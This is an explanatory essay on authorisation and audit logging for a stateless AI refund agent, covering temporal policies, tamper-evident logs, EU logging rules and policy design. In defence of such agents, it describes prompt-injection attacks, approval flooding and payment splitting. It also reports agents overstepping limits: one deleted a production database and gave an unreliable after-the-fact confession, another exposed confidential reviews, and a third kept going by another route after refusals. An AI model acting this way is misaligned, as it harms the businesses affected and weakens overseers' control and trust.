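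A rule that adds up requests may or may not count refused attempts. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* counts them. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes the same kind of event as recorded "for each authorized request", which suggests that refused attempts don't count. If they do, a customer who talks the agent into requesting $400 three times could use up the shop's $1,000 limit without receiving anything. The shop can safely find out which is true by using AWS's mode that logs decisions without enforcing them.

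### One session at a time

Temporal policies can't take earlier sessions into account. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the gateway considers only events with the same session identifier as the current request, and a new identifier starts an empty history. The shop's own software supplies that identifier, so the model can't reset the count unless it can change the identifier. A customer can reset the count by starting another chat, because AWS recommends a new identifier for every conversation. AWS warns in its authoring guide that a limit of this kind "is not a security control against a determined caller".

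AWS's article on writing policies in plain language gives a daily cap across all of a customer's concurrent sessions as an example of a rule that Dogwood can't enforce. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* suggests enforcing a limit of ten transfers a day by using the same identifier for all of a user's conversations. The two accounts are consistent because the shared identifier makes those conversations count as one session, with no change to the policy language.

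The shop could try to stretch the trick further, with one identifier for all the day's refunds. Several features of the service make this a poor idea:

- The gateway keeps a separate history for each authenticated caller, so every request would have to arrive in the agent's own name instead of the customer's.
- AWS allows only one authorization request at a time in each session, so at busy times customers would queue behind one another.
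- Adding or updating a temporal policy ends the open sessions. If the shop had paid $700 by noon and then lowered its limit to $800, the new history would start at zero and the agent could pay up to $800 more.

The look-up rule suits temporal policies well, because its history should end with the session. The daily limit belongs in the ledger.

If the record of an agent's past actions is lost, a rule that permits refunds only after a look-up blocks every refund, while a rule that forbids outside messages after the agent has read patient data allows every message. According to AWS's documentation, the gateway rejects requests without a session identifier when a temporal policy applies. The article about the private bank states that the gateway generates an identifier instead. If the article is right, a programming mistake that left out the identifier would give every call an empty history,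 and prohibitions like the one on outside messages would silently stop working.

### The cost of keeping a history

Someone has to protect every history, because a full record of the refund agent's calls would contain order numbers, addresses and the text of its emails. According to InfoQ's report on Dogwood, the operator has to add several things, including trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a rule for deleting old records. One customer organisation's history must never reach another organisation. AWS released Dogwood's interpreter for testing and doesn't recommend it for production.

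The shop can store much less than a full record, because an automaton needs only its current state, not the events that led to it.

| Rule | The least the shop can store | When it can delete this |
|---|---|---|
| Look up before refunding | The order numbers read in the session | When the session ends |
| $100 per order | The order number and the amount refunded or reserved | When the order is too old for a refund |
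| $1,000 a day | One total for payments and one for reservations | When the day is over and every payment has a known outcome |

Deleting records too early breaks a rule about past actions, just as never keeping them does. AWS's temporal policies cover at most the past 24 hours. That is long enough for the first rule, but under the second, a customer who came back on the third day could claim another $100.

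Storing only totals also has a drawback. If at noon the shop introduces a limit of five refunds a day, it can't tell from a total of $700 how many refunds it has already made that day, as it could from a list of events.

The rule must also define "a day." If the total resets at midnight, the agent can pay $1,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $1,000 twenty minutes later. Limiting the total over the past 24 hours prevents this, but the shop must then store the time of each refund. Dogwood uses rolling windows like this, and AWS plans to add windows that reset at fixed times.

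Rules about history are also slower to evaluate and harder to analyse. A Dogwood decision can take longer as the record grows. AWS's tools for reasoning mathematically about a set of Cedar policies don't work on temporal conditions. In *Strobilus*, Baldo, Di Gianantonio and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of Cedar's advantages by adding state to Cedar itself. They report that their prototype may be considerably faster than keeping the data in a separate system.

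Finally, the ledger can become unreachable. If the enforcement point then refuses all refunds, customers have to wait. If it allows them, the daily limit isn't enforced. The shop can reduce this problem by dividing the limit among its servers in advance. Four servers with $250 each can keep issuing refunds for a while without the ledger, and together they can't exceed $1,000. However, one server may run out and turn a customer away while the other three have money left.

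## What should be logged, and what can a log prove?

A running total is enough to enforce the shop's daily limit, but it doesn't show who received the money, which sessions requested it or what the shop refused. Those details belong in the audit log, where the system, not the model, records requests, decisions and effects. The shop can ask a human clerk on Friday about a complaint she handled on Monday, but the refund agent retains nothing from Monday, so the log is the only continuous record of what it did.

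### Asking the agent why

Suppose a manager opens a new session and asks why the agent refunded $100 on order 4417 the day before. The model receives her question, its usual instructions and whatever it looks up in the order record. Its answer might be that the dinner set arrived broken and that $100 was the most it could pay. This may be right, but the model inferred it from records the manager could have read herself. If an instruction planted in the customer's message had caused the refund, the model could easily produce the same answer, because that message is no longer in its context.

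Anthropic's API accepts replies that the model never produced, so the manager could test this by sending a made-up transcript in which the agent refunds $500 and then asking why it did so. Any reason the model gave would be for a refund that never happened.

Asking in the same session is only somewhat better. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprinted the "confession" that followed the deletion of PocketOS's database and treated it as reliable, saying that the model "did not hallucinate". PocketOS's engineers had asked about a broken safety rule, so their question assumed that the model had broken one. They asked in the chat window, where the model could probably still read its earlier calls, but the model wrote the confession after the event, in reply to an accusation. Some of the confession's claims are much easier to check than others.

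| Claim in the confession | Record that could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The user's messages |
| The agent had not read Railway's documentation | The list of its tool calls |
| Its rules prohibited what it did | The rules in its context |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | None |

The user's messages matter because Business Today also reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", which sounds a lot like a request to delete something. The claim about the rules is also shaky, because the rule that the model quoted covers destructive git commands, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API. Nobody can check the guess in a log, because a log contains only text and calls and doesn't record what the model assumed.

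Silverlock warns against trusting such accounts because an attacker can influence them through the same text that influenced the agent's actions. For example, a planted instruction could end with "if anyone asks, say that a manager approved this". Silverlock accepts reports from the model only as a supplement to records from outside components. The confession was useful as a supplement because it pointed investigators to calls and rules they could check.

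An experiment is a better way to find out why the model made a request. If the shop saved the exact context at the time and can still use the same model version, it can rerun the step, perhaps 50 times with a suspicious sentence and 50 times without it. If the model requests $250 in 40 of the runs with the sentence and in none of the others, the sentence very probably caused the request. Chen's test of restoring a lost rule to a summary worked the same way.

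### One entry, field by field

Here is an entry for the $250 refund on the coffee machine, which the enforcement point refused.

| Field | Value in this entry | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 20418, Thursday 14:03:27 | The enforcement point |
| Session | 7c41 | The service that opens sessions |
| User | Customer 55190 | The website login |
| Agent | Refund agent, instructions version 12 | The agent's credential and the harness |
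| Model version | The provider's exact version name | The harness |
| Hash of the context | 9f3a…07e1 | The harness |
| Policy version | 31 | The policy store |
| Call and arguments | Refund, order 5120, $250 | The model |
| Facts checked | $0 refunded on this order, $480 today | The payment ledger |
| Decision and rule | Refused, above $100 per order | The enforcement point |
| Approval | None | The system that staff use for approvals |
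| Result | Not sent to the payment service | The enforcement point |

The model supplied only the call and its arguments. The enforcement point should write the log entry, because it made the decision and the model can't edit the enforcement point's entries. When the shop pays a refund, the payment service records the result in a separate entry with the same request number, so that an investigator can match the two. The enforcement point should write its entry before it forwards the request. A crash then leaves a request without a result, which staff can follow up, instead of a payment that nobody can trace to a request.

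A plain hash works like the keyed hash in a macaroon, but without the secret key. The same text always gives the same short code, and finding another text with that code is practically impossible. An investigator can therefore use the hash of the context to confirm that a saved context is the one the model received at 14:03, but not to recover a context that nobody saved. The shop should trust this field a little less than the decision, because an agent that can run code beside the harness might be able to alter what the harness reports.

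The entry includes the policy version because limits change. If the shop raises its limit to $300 in December, the refusal from November will look like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know which policy applied. The entry also records the ledger totals because they change too. For the rule, the enforcement point should record the condition that failed, since "denied by default" alone would be accurate but nearly useless.

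Silverlock would add whether each action read, created, updated or deleted data, and how much of it. Reading ten thousand customer records is a very different incident from changing them, but an ordinary application log may show both as calls to the same database. Silverlock also separates the scope an agent requested from the scope the system worked out. A request for "this customer's orders" might cover three orders or three thousand.

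The component that carries out an action should report the result, because the action may differ from what the enforcement point approved. In InfoQ's demonstration gateway, the policy check covers a hash of the planned change, but nothing ties that hash to the files the next program runs. A log of approvals could therefore record one plan while the servers received another.

InfoQ's printed code also shows how easily a log can miss refused requests. The gateway answers a forbidden request with an error. Tracing starts in the program that carries out approved changes, so a refused request never reaches it. InfoQ makes clear that its code only illustrates where such recording belongs. A team that copied it as printed would get a detailed history of what its agents were allowed to do but, from this code at least, no record of the requests that were refused.

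The log should include refusals because they are the evidence that the check works. If it contains only successes, a week without forbidden payments might mean either that no agent requested one or that the enforcement point blocked 300 such requests.

### A chain that shows alterations

Someone with access to the log store can change an entry afterwards. A hash chain makes such a change detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

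h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is any fixed starting value. For three entries:

```
h1 = H(h0, "refused $250, order 5120")
h2 = H(h1, "paid $60, order 6031")
h3 = H(h2, "refused $40, order 7702")
```

Suppose an employee steals $30 and changes the $60 to $90 to hide it. Anyone who recalculates h2 will get a different hash from the stored one. If the employee replaces h2 as well, h3 no longer matches, because the system calculated it from the old h2. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the end of the log.

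Recalculating the hashes is easy because it needs no secret, and a short program could redo a million entries in seconds. The new chain would pass every check, because each hash would fit the one before it. The shop therefore has to keep the latest hash somewhere the employee can't reach, for example by sending it to its accountants every hour. If the employee rewrites the chain, its hash will no longer match the accountants' copy. The outside copy also lets the shop detect when an employee has deleted the last fifty entries, which the other checks would miss because the shorter chain is still consistent. It doesn't protect entries written since the last hourly copy.

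Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a stronger version for machines that can only occasionally contact a trusted computer, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank. The wallet and the bank share a secret key. For each entry, the wallet uses the key to calculate a code over the hash chain, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An attacker who takes over the wallet after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the attacker can't make valid codes for altered versions of the first 500 entries. The bank still has the original key, so it can recalculate every code.

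Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over a machine controls what it logs from then on. Cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries, but preventing deletion takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. The two mention that Cliff Stoll, known for tracking a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

They also point out that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one doesn't need their method, because it can send each log entry there as soon as it writes it. Most online shops have such a connection, so the refund agent's enforcement point can send every entry to a separate log store that lets it add entries but not change them. The hash chain then mainly guards against tampering by the people who run the log store.

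### Proving that one entry is in the log

Suppose the customer with the coffee machine complains to her card company, and the shop wants to prove that its log contains an entry for the refusal. With a hash chain, the shop would have to supply every entry from that one to the latest, including those of other customers, or at least a hash of each.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, and so on until one hash is left, called the root. Here is a tree for eight entries:

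```
                 root
             /          \
        h(1-4)          h(5-8)
        /    \          /    \
   h(1-2)  h(3-4)  h(5-6)  h(7-8)
    /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
   1    2  3    4  5    6  7    8
```

If the refusal is entry 3, the shop gives the card company that entry and three hashes: those of entry 4, of the pair 1–2 and of the group 5–8. The card company hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, then with the hash of the pair 1–2, and then with the hash of the group 5–8. If the result equals the root it already has, entry 3 is in the log. The card company receives no readable text from the other seven entries.

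Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings take a log from one entry to just over a million, so the proof for a log of that size needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the common hash length of 32 bytes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a prototype on 80 million events. Proving that any one of them was in the log took 3 kilobytes of data, where a classic hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

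Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the start, whereas Schneier and Kelsey assume the machine is trustworthy until someone breaks into it. A dishonest shop could keep two internally consistent trees, one with the refusal for the card company and one without it for the tax inspector. Crosby and Wallach therefore have the log's operator sign each root, and whoever receives a signed root passes it on to independent auditors, who compare the roots they receive. Their history tree also allows a short proof that a newer root covers everything an older one did, so an auditor can catch an operator who goes back and starts a different version.

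This works only if at least one honest auditor does the comparison. As Crosby and Wallach write, "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." A matching root also doesn't show that an entry is true. If a faulty enforcement point records $25 instead of $250, the tree will preserve the wrong amount.

### What many refusals add up to

The refund agent can't notice that the same request has been refused all week, but the shop can. In this invented but plausible example, the agent handled 6,000 sessions in one week and the enforcement point refused 300 requests, counted here by type.

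| Refused request | Refusals | Sessions | Customers | What staff find when they look closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool called "exchange item", which doesn't exist | 90 | 88 | 87 | Customers wanted a replacement, not money |
| Refund of exactly $150 | 64 | 60 | 60 | All used version 13 of the instructions |
| Refund between $101 and $110 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Staff later paid 46 of them by hand |
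| Mail to an address that isn't on the order | 96 | 41 | 2 | The messages are almost identical |

The agent needs an exchange tool, and the model has been calling one that doesn't exist. The $150 requests come from a bad instruction. Version 12 was used in 3,100 sessions and version 13 in 2,900, and no version 12 session made this request, so someone probably typed the wrong limit into version 13. The policy itself looks wrong for refunds just above $100. Perhaps postage pushes a $95 lamp over the limit, and staff have been correcting the result by hand without telling anyone. The emails look like an attack by two people.

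Most of these sessions contained a single refusal, so even a careful reader of one session would have seen nothing unusual. The number of sessions and customers is usually more informative than the number of refusals, because one agent stuck in a loop can produce 96 refusals in a minute.

Silverlock warns that repeated refusals prove very little by themselves, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. The 87 customers who wanted an exchange could be one person with 87 accounts. It proposes widening permissions only if the refusals coincide with failed work and both the task's definition and the data's owner support the change. The 46 refunds just above $100 that staff paid by hand are this kind of evidence, because the staff looked at the cases and the agent had no part in the decision.

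Successful requests need the same treatment, because a fraud that stays within the limits produces no refusals to count. For example, someone could tell the same broken-lamp story from many new accounts.

Once staff have fixed the tool list, the instructions or the limit, every new session benefits, although no session remembers the problem.

### Where logging falls short

An action that bypasses the enforcement point leaves no entry in its log. If the agent found a forgotten payment token and used it directly, the shop's log would not show the payment. Silverlock lists encrypted traffic, activity outside the monitored routes and failures of the recording software as gaps that a system should report openly. The shop can find some of these gaps by comparing records from different components. If the payment service recorded 212 refunds today and the audit log contains 211 permissions, either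 someone bypassed the check or the log lost an entry. Numbering the entries helps to tell which, since a lost entry leaves a missing number.

Logs also collect data the shop would rather not keep. The arguments of a mail call include an address and the text of a letter, and a poorly written harness might record the credential too. An attacker who reads the log then gets customers' data and perhaps a working token. Silverlock argues that useful logging doesn't require storing every prompt and reply in full. An order number is usually enough to identify the case without the customer's name.

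Deleting personal data from a hash chain is awkward, because removing an entry looks the same as tampering with it. The shop can keep the letter in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the log, so it can delete the letter later without breaking the chain. For something short, such as a phone number, it should add a random value before hashing, or anyone could find the number by trying every possibility. Crosby and Wallach offer a more general solution that lets the operator delete old events under agreed rules and prove that it deleted no others. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry separately, so the shop could let an accountant read the payments but not the letters.

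Even a small shop can log more than one person can read. If each of the 6,000 weekly sessions produces five entries, someone who spends ten seconds on each needs 83 hours to read a week's log. Software has to do the counting, and people have to choose which entries to read, such as the refusals, the largest refunds and a random sample of the rest. An attacker who knows this can hide a revealing entry among thousands of routine ones.

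A log doesn't prevent the actions it records. Even the best log would only have described the PocketOS deletion sooner. The shop can give logging a small role in prevention by having the enforcement point refuse any refund it can't record, but then refunds stop whenever the log store is down.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as AI used as a component that protects people from injury. The classification doesn't depend on whether a system is an agent, and an agent that refunds crockery purchases probably belongs to neither group.

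*Article 12*, as adopted by the EU in 2024 and published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, follow the system once it is on the market and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't specify fields for other systems or mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

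Logs must be kept for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, this duty applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the same minimum for providers, who develop the system or put it on the market. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a company that rents a hosted agent should find out which records the host keeps and for how long.

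None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of 8 July, sets the dates.

| High-risk systems | Logging and retention duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit of a model was on sale in time, later units of the same unchanged model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

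Companies may also disagree about how much to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. Article 12's wording allows this reading but doesn't require it, since outside biometrics it never mentions the people involved. The paper's point also applies to the shop. If a member of staff approves a $250 refund, the log entry will show her name and the time, but not whether she looked at the photograph.

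## Who decides what the agent may do, and what if the policy is wrong?

The shop's refund policy contains a mistake. It limits refunds to $100 per order but never compares the refund with the price, so the agent may refund $100 for a lamp that cost $60. The enforcement point will allow this in every session, and the audit log will show a properly authorized payment. One more condition would fix it:

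```
and ledger.refunded(order) + amount <= order.price
```

But someone has to notice that it is missing. Where the policy comes from affects how likely someone is to notice and what other mistakes to expect.

| Source of the policy | Who decides, and when | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Staff, before any request arrives | Too loose for most tasks, or too strict for an unusual one |
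| Rules generated for each task | Software, after reading the request | Misreads the request or lacks a fact that matters |
| Approval of single actions | A person, just before the action | Approves without looking |

Most real systems combine these.

### Fixed rules

Fixed rules suit the refund agent better than a general assistant. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a programmer who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but it needs nothing else in the programmer's account. Nobody could have written a rule allowing only those actions before the request arrived. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment.

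In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) measured how much fixed rules limit such an assistant. Their agent handled files and email on a Linux computer and attempted 20 tasks, five times each, under four policies. The researchers also planted an email from an employee that told the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Stopped inappropriate forwarding? |
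|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Rules generated for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The zero slightly understates how well fixed rules can work, because every task involved writing something and no sensible administrator would choose that policy for those tasks. The policy in the second row is more realistic. It blocked deletions but let the agent forward the confidential mail when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox.

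An agent can still make mistakes within a sensible limit, as with the $60 lamp. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a $500 payment limit doesn't mean an agent may pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100.

### Rules generated for each task

The last row of the table shows Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built. As in Sapien, a language model that never sees the emails writes the rules, and ordinary software checks each action. Besides the user's request, Conseca's model reads information that the developer trusts, such as the list of email addresses. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested.

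Keeping the model from reading the emails also has a drawback. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the model has to write rules for tasks it hasn't seen. Sapien avoids this by extending its policy as the agent reads. Conseca also checks each action separately, so if it allowed one email, it would allow any number of them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that an attacker who controls the agent could assemble a harmful plan from steps that each look harmless. Conseca's results are preliminary, since they come from 20 invented tasks and a model that is now old, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

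*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver instead of a model to choose permissions. The agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes allow each call, finds the lowest-weight set of scopes that covers the whole plan, and asks the user to approve any she hasn't already granted. A scope's weight depends on how many operations it allows. A solver is useful because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way.

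When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose permissions, three proprietary models from 2025 found the optimal permissions in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. Human developers made similar mistakes. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when its tools needed only 32. The extra operations let it change and delete mail, although it was advertised as only reading mail.

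"Optimal" here means the fewest operations, which isn't always the least dangerous. A scope with five ways to delete files would rank ahead of one with thirty ways to read them, unless the developer changes the ranking formula. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two scopes may each be sufficient even though neither contains the other, in which case the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to grant. MiniScope also doesn't check the contents of a call. Once the user has allowed the agent to send mail, a planted instruction can change the recipient without the user being asked again.

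### Least privilege depends on the plan

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the plan it receives, but the agent could have chosen a better plan. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. One plan processes those records on the company's own computers. Another retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the task can be done without the broader dataset or the outside service.

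Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. Let *g* be the goal, *q* the quality the user requires and Π_q(*g*) the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality. *A*(π) stands for the permissions that plan π needs, and *G* for those in the current grant. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π_q(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

The plan must be good enough, and the grant must already include every permission it needs. If the grant *G* contains only "read approved records" and "send the report", the system can use the local plan but not the outside service. If no adequate plan fits within the grant, the system can request a specific extension, offer a more modest result or ask the user to clarify.

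The formula doesn't determine which of two plans to use when both fit. Zhou and Zhang would compare the plans by how much access and disclosure each requires, its cost, and the effort it takes from the user. Sometimes neither plan is clearly better, for instance when one reads sensitive files locally and the other sends less sensitive files to an outside company.

The refund agent could assess the claim for the cracked lamp by reading one order and looking at the photograph. It could also take a more intrusive approach and read the customer's entire purchase history to judge whether she is honest. Because each session starts afresh, the agent may choose the first approach on Monday and the second on Tuesday, so the grant has to exclude the purchase history if the shop doesn't want the agent to read it.

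### How a correct policy gets lost

A correct policy can also become wrong between approval and enforcement. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records the content and recipient correctly, but the system then issues a token that permits sending mail in general. The mail service receives only the token, so it will accept the token and deliver the message even if the agent addresses the summary to Bob.

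Zhou and Zhang state the requirement that this system violates as

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

*P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. ℰ gives the effects that those controls allow, α describes these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. The implementation must allow only effects that the policy permits. The token fails this requirement because it allows any message to anyone, while ⟦*P*⟧ here contains only "send the summary to Alice". An implementation that blocked some messages to Alice would still meet the requirement, though it would be less useful.

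Conseca's published example has a small mismatch between a rule and its written explanation. According to the explanation, the recipient must be one of the users on the work email list. The rule only checks whether the address contains "@work.com", so it would accept people who aren't on the list and, as printed, even an outside address ending in "@work.com.example.net". A user who approved the explanation would have agreed to fewer recipients than the rule allows.

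In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested software in which a user sets plain rules, such as "never delete anything", and a language model decides which tools each rule covers. When a rule prohibited one type of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools of that type and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan concludes that the software isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower.

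### Read-only access that revealed too much

A permission can be technically narrow and still allow too much. In *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, Platonov and Turner (2026) describe Ocean, an assistant at their software company, Evil Martians. Employees ask Ocean questions about projects and staffing, and it answers by writing its own database queries. The software rejected any query that would change data and returned at most 500 rows.

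This was reasonable while most of the data was open to the whole company. Then the company added peer reviews to the same database, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them. The developers tested this on demonstration data by requesting the active reviews with their feedback and scores, using no trick or planted instruction. Ocean returned all of it, along with the reviewers' names, which they had not requested. The application already had rules about who could see which review, but Ocean queried the database directly, bypassing them.

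Read-only access limits what the agent can change, but the company also needed to limit which rows and columns each employee could see. Under the new policy, Ocean can return only the dates and identification numbers of active reviews assigned to the person asking. Ocean can still run free-form queries on tables that are open to everyone, but it queries restricted tables through a simpler tool that applies the policy. If a developer adds a table without a policy, Ocean can't read it. In a repeat of the test, the feedback and scores never reached the model.

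The original permission was about right when the developers chose it but became too broad when the data changed. The shop could make the same mistake by adding staff notes about suspected fraud to the order record, which the refund agent is allowed to read.

### How carefully people approve

The shop might hope that a person will catch what the rules miss. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's instructions required eleven of them. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the instructions. One group decided on every action. For the second group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

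| How the group controlled the assistant | Questions per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the system asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model decided on routine actions | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

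The approval rates in the last column aren't fully comparable, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the question. Nearly everyone approved a harmless call to the airport. Without that call, the rates for the first and last groups were 32% and 61%. Nobody was risking real money, and Yan added people to the last group after the initial random assignment. Still, even the most careful group let through two in five unrequested actions. That group also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

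Professionals may do no better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But according to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, people in a test by Anthropic stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 89% and missed 116. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so an independent test would be welcome.

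Some requests are impossible to judge from what the user sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A staff member who sees "Refund $250 on order 5120?" can't tell that the customer has reported four broken coffee machines this year. The request should include her refund history and the photograph.

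Attackers can exploit tired reviewers and gaps in the policy. In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding a simulated approver with requests always worked when the system didn't limit the number of requests, and worked in 45% to 60% of trials when it did. Splitting a payment into small pieces also always worked, because the policy didn't require approval for small payments. A limit on the total amount stopped this completely.

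A sandbox reduces approval requests, because the agent needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer requests in Claude Code. But the sandbox has to be set up correctly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox would do little for the refund agent, whose risky action, paying a refund, reaches outside it. The agent's $100 limit reduces requests instead, since staff review only refunds above it and can take time over each one.

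### An approval that outlasts the session

Suppose a staff member approves the $250 refund on Thursday evening, after the customer has closed the chat. When the customer returns on Friday, a new session opens. If the approval was recorded only in Thursday's context, the agent has to ask staff again.

MiniScope offers a user the choice of allowing a permission once, for this session or always, and deletes session permissions when the session ends. None of these fits the coffee machine. "This session" is over by Friday, and "always" would let the agent refund $250 to anyone. The shop needs a narrower record:

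```
approval 902
action:    refund on order 5120, up to $250
approver:  staff member 12
valid:     7 days, for one refund
cancel if: staff open a fraud investigation
```

When the agent requests a $250 refund in Friday's session, the enforcement point finds this record and permits the refund. It must mark the approval as used in the same step that reserves the money, or requests from two browser tabs could each result in a $250 refund. The harness should also show the model any open approvals along with the order. Otherwise the agent would probably never request $250, because its instructions mention a $100 limit.

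hoop.dev, which sells software that controls access to databases, handles the waiting in a similar way. Its gateway can refuse a request at once and return an approval number, and the agent resends the identical request after a person has approved it. "Identical" is easy to satisfy for a refund, which consists of an order number and an amount. It is harder for a database query, which a new session might word differently.

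One approval can cover several calls if they all carry out the same decision, as Zhou and Zhang suggest, so staff don't have to approve the email that confirms the refund separately. But an approval should expire, for the same reason a token should. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from keeping permissions minimal over their lifetime.

The shop also has to store staff refusals. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several requests, then watching the agent continue by another route and being unsure whether it still respected the intended boundary. A stateless agent also forgets refusals between sessions. If staff reject the $250 on Thursday and nobody records it, Friday's session can send the same question to a different colleague, and a customer who keeps asking would eventually find someone who says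 yes.

### When a rule blocks useful work

Critics of fixed rules can point to customers with valid claims for $105. The rule blocks them just as it blocks a thief, and it can't account for reasons its writer didn't foresee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these systems by wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop.

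Some overblocking comes from the model. After Evil Martians restricted Ocean, an employee asked about all current reviews in the company, and Ocean answered that it had no tool for this, although it could have listed the reviews the employee was allowed to see. The developers kept the access rules unchanged and explained in the prompt that "all" means everything visible to the person asking. Ocean then included those reviews in its answer.

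When the rule is too strict, staff can change it between sessions. The shop can first test a change by running last week's requests through the proposed policy. In the invented week of refusals above, raising the limit to $110 would have allowed 50 more refunds. Staff paid 46 of them by hand anyway, so the change would have cost at most 4 × $110 = $440 and saved a good deal of work. This estimate assumes that customers behave as before, but once they learn of the new limit, some may claim $110 for damage they would have valued at $90.

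Revising the policy doesn't help a customer who is waiting now, so the shop still needs staff who can approve exceptions. It also needs a named person responsible for each policy change, preferably someone other than the developer who wants the agent to refuse less. On balance, this arrangement suits the refund agent better than writing new rules for every request, because the agent's work is repetitive and the person making the request benefits from a generous rule. Generated rules, within fixed limits, make more sense for a personal assistant whose task changes every hour.

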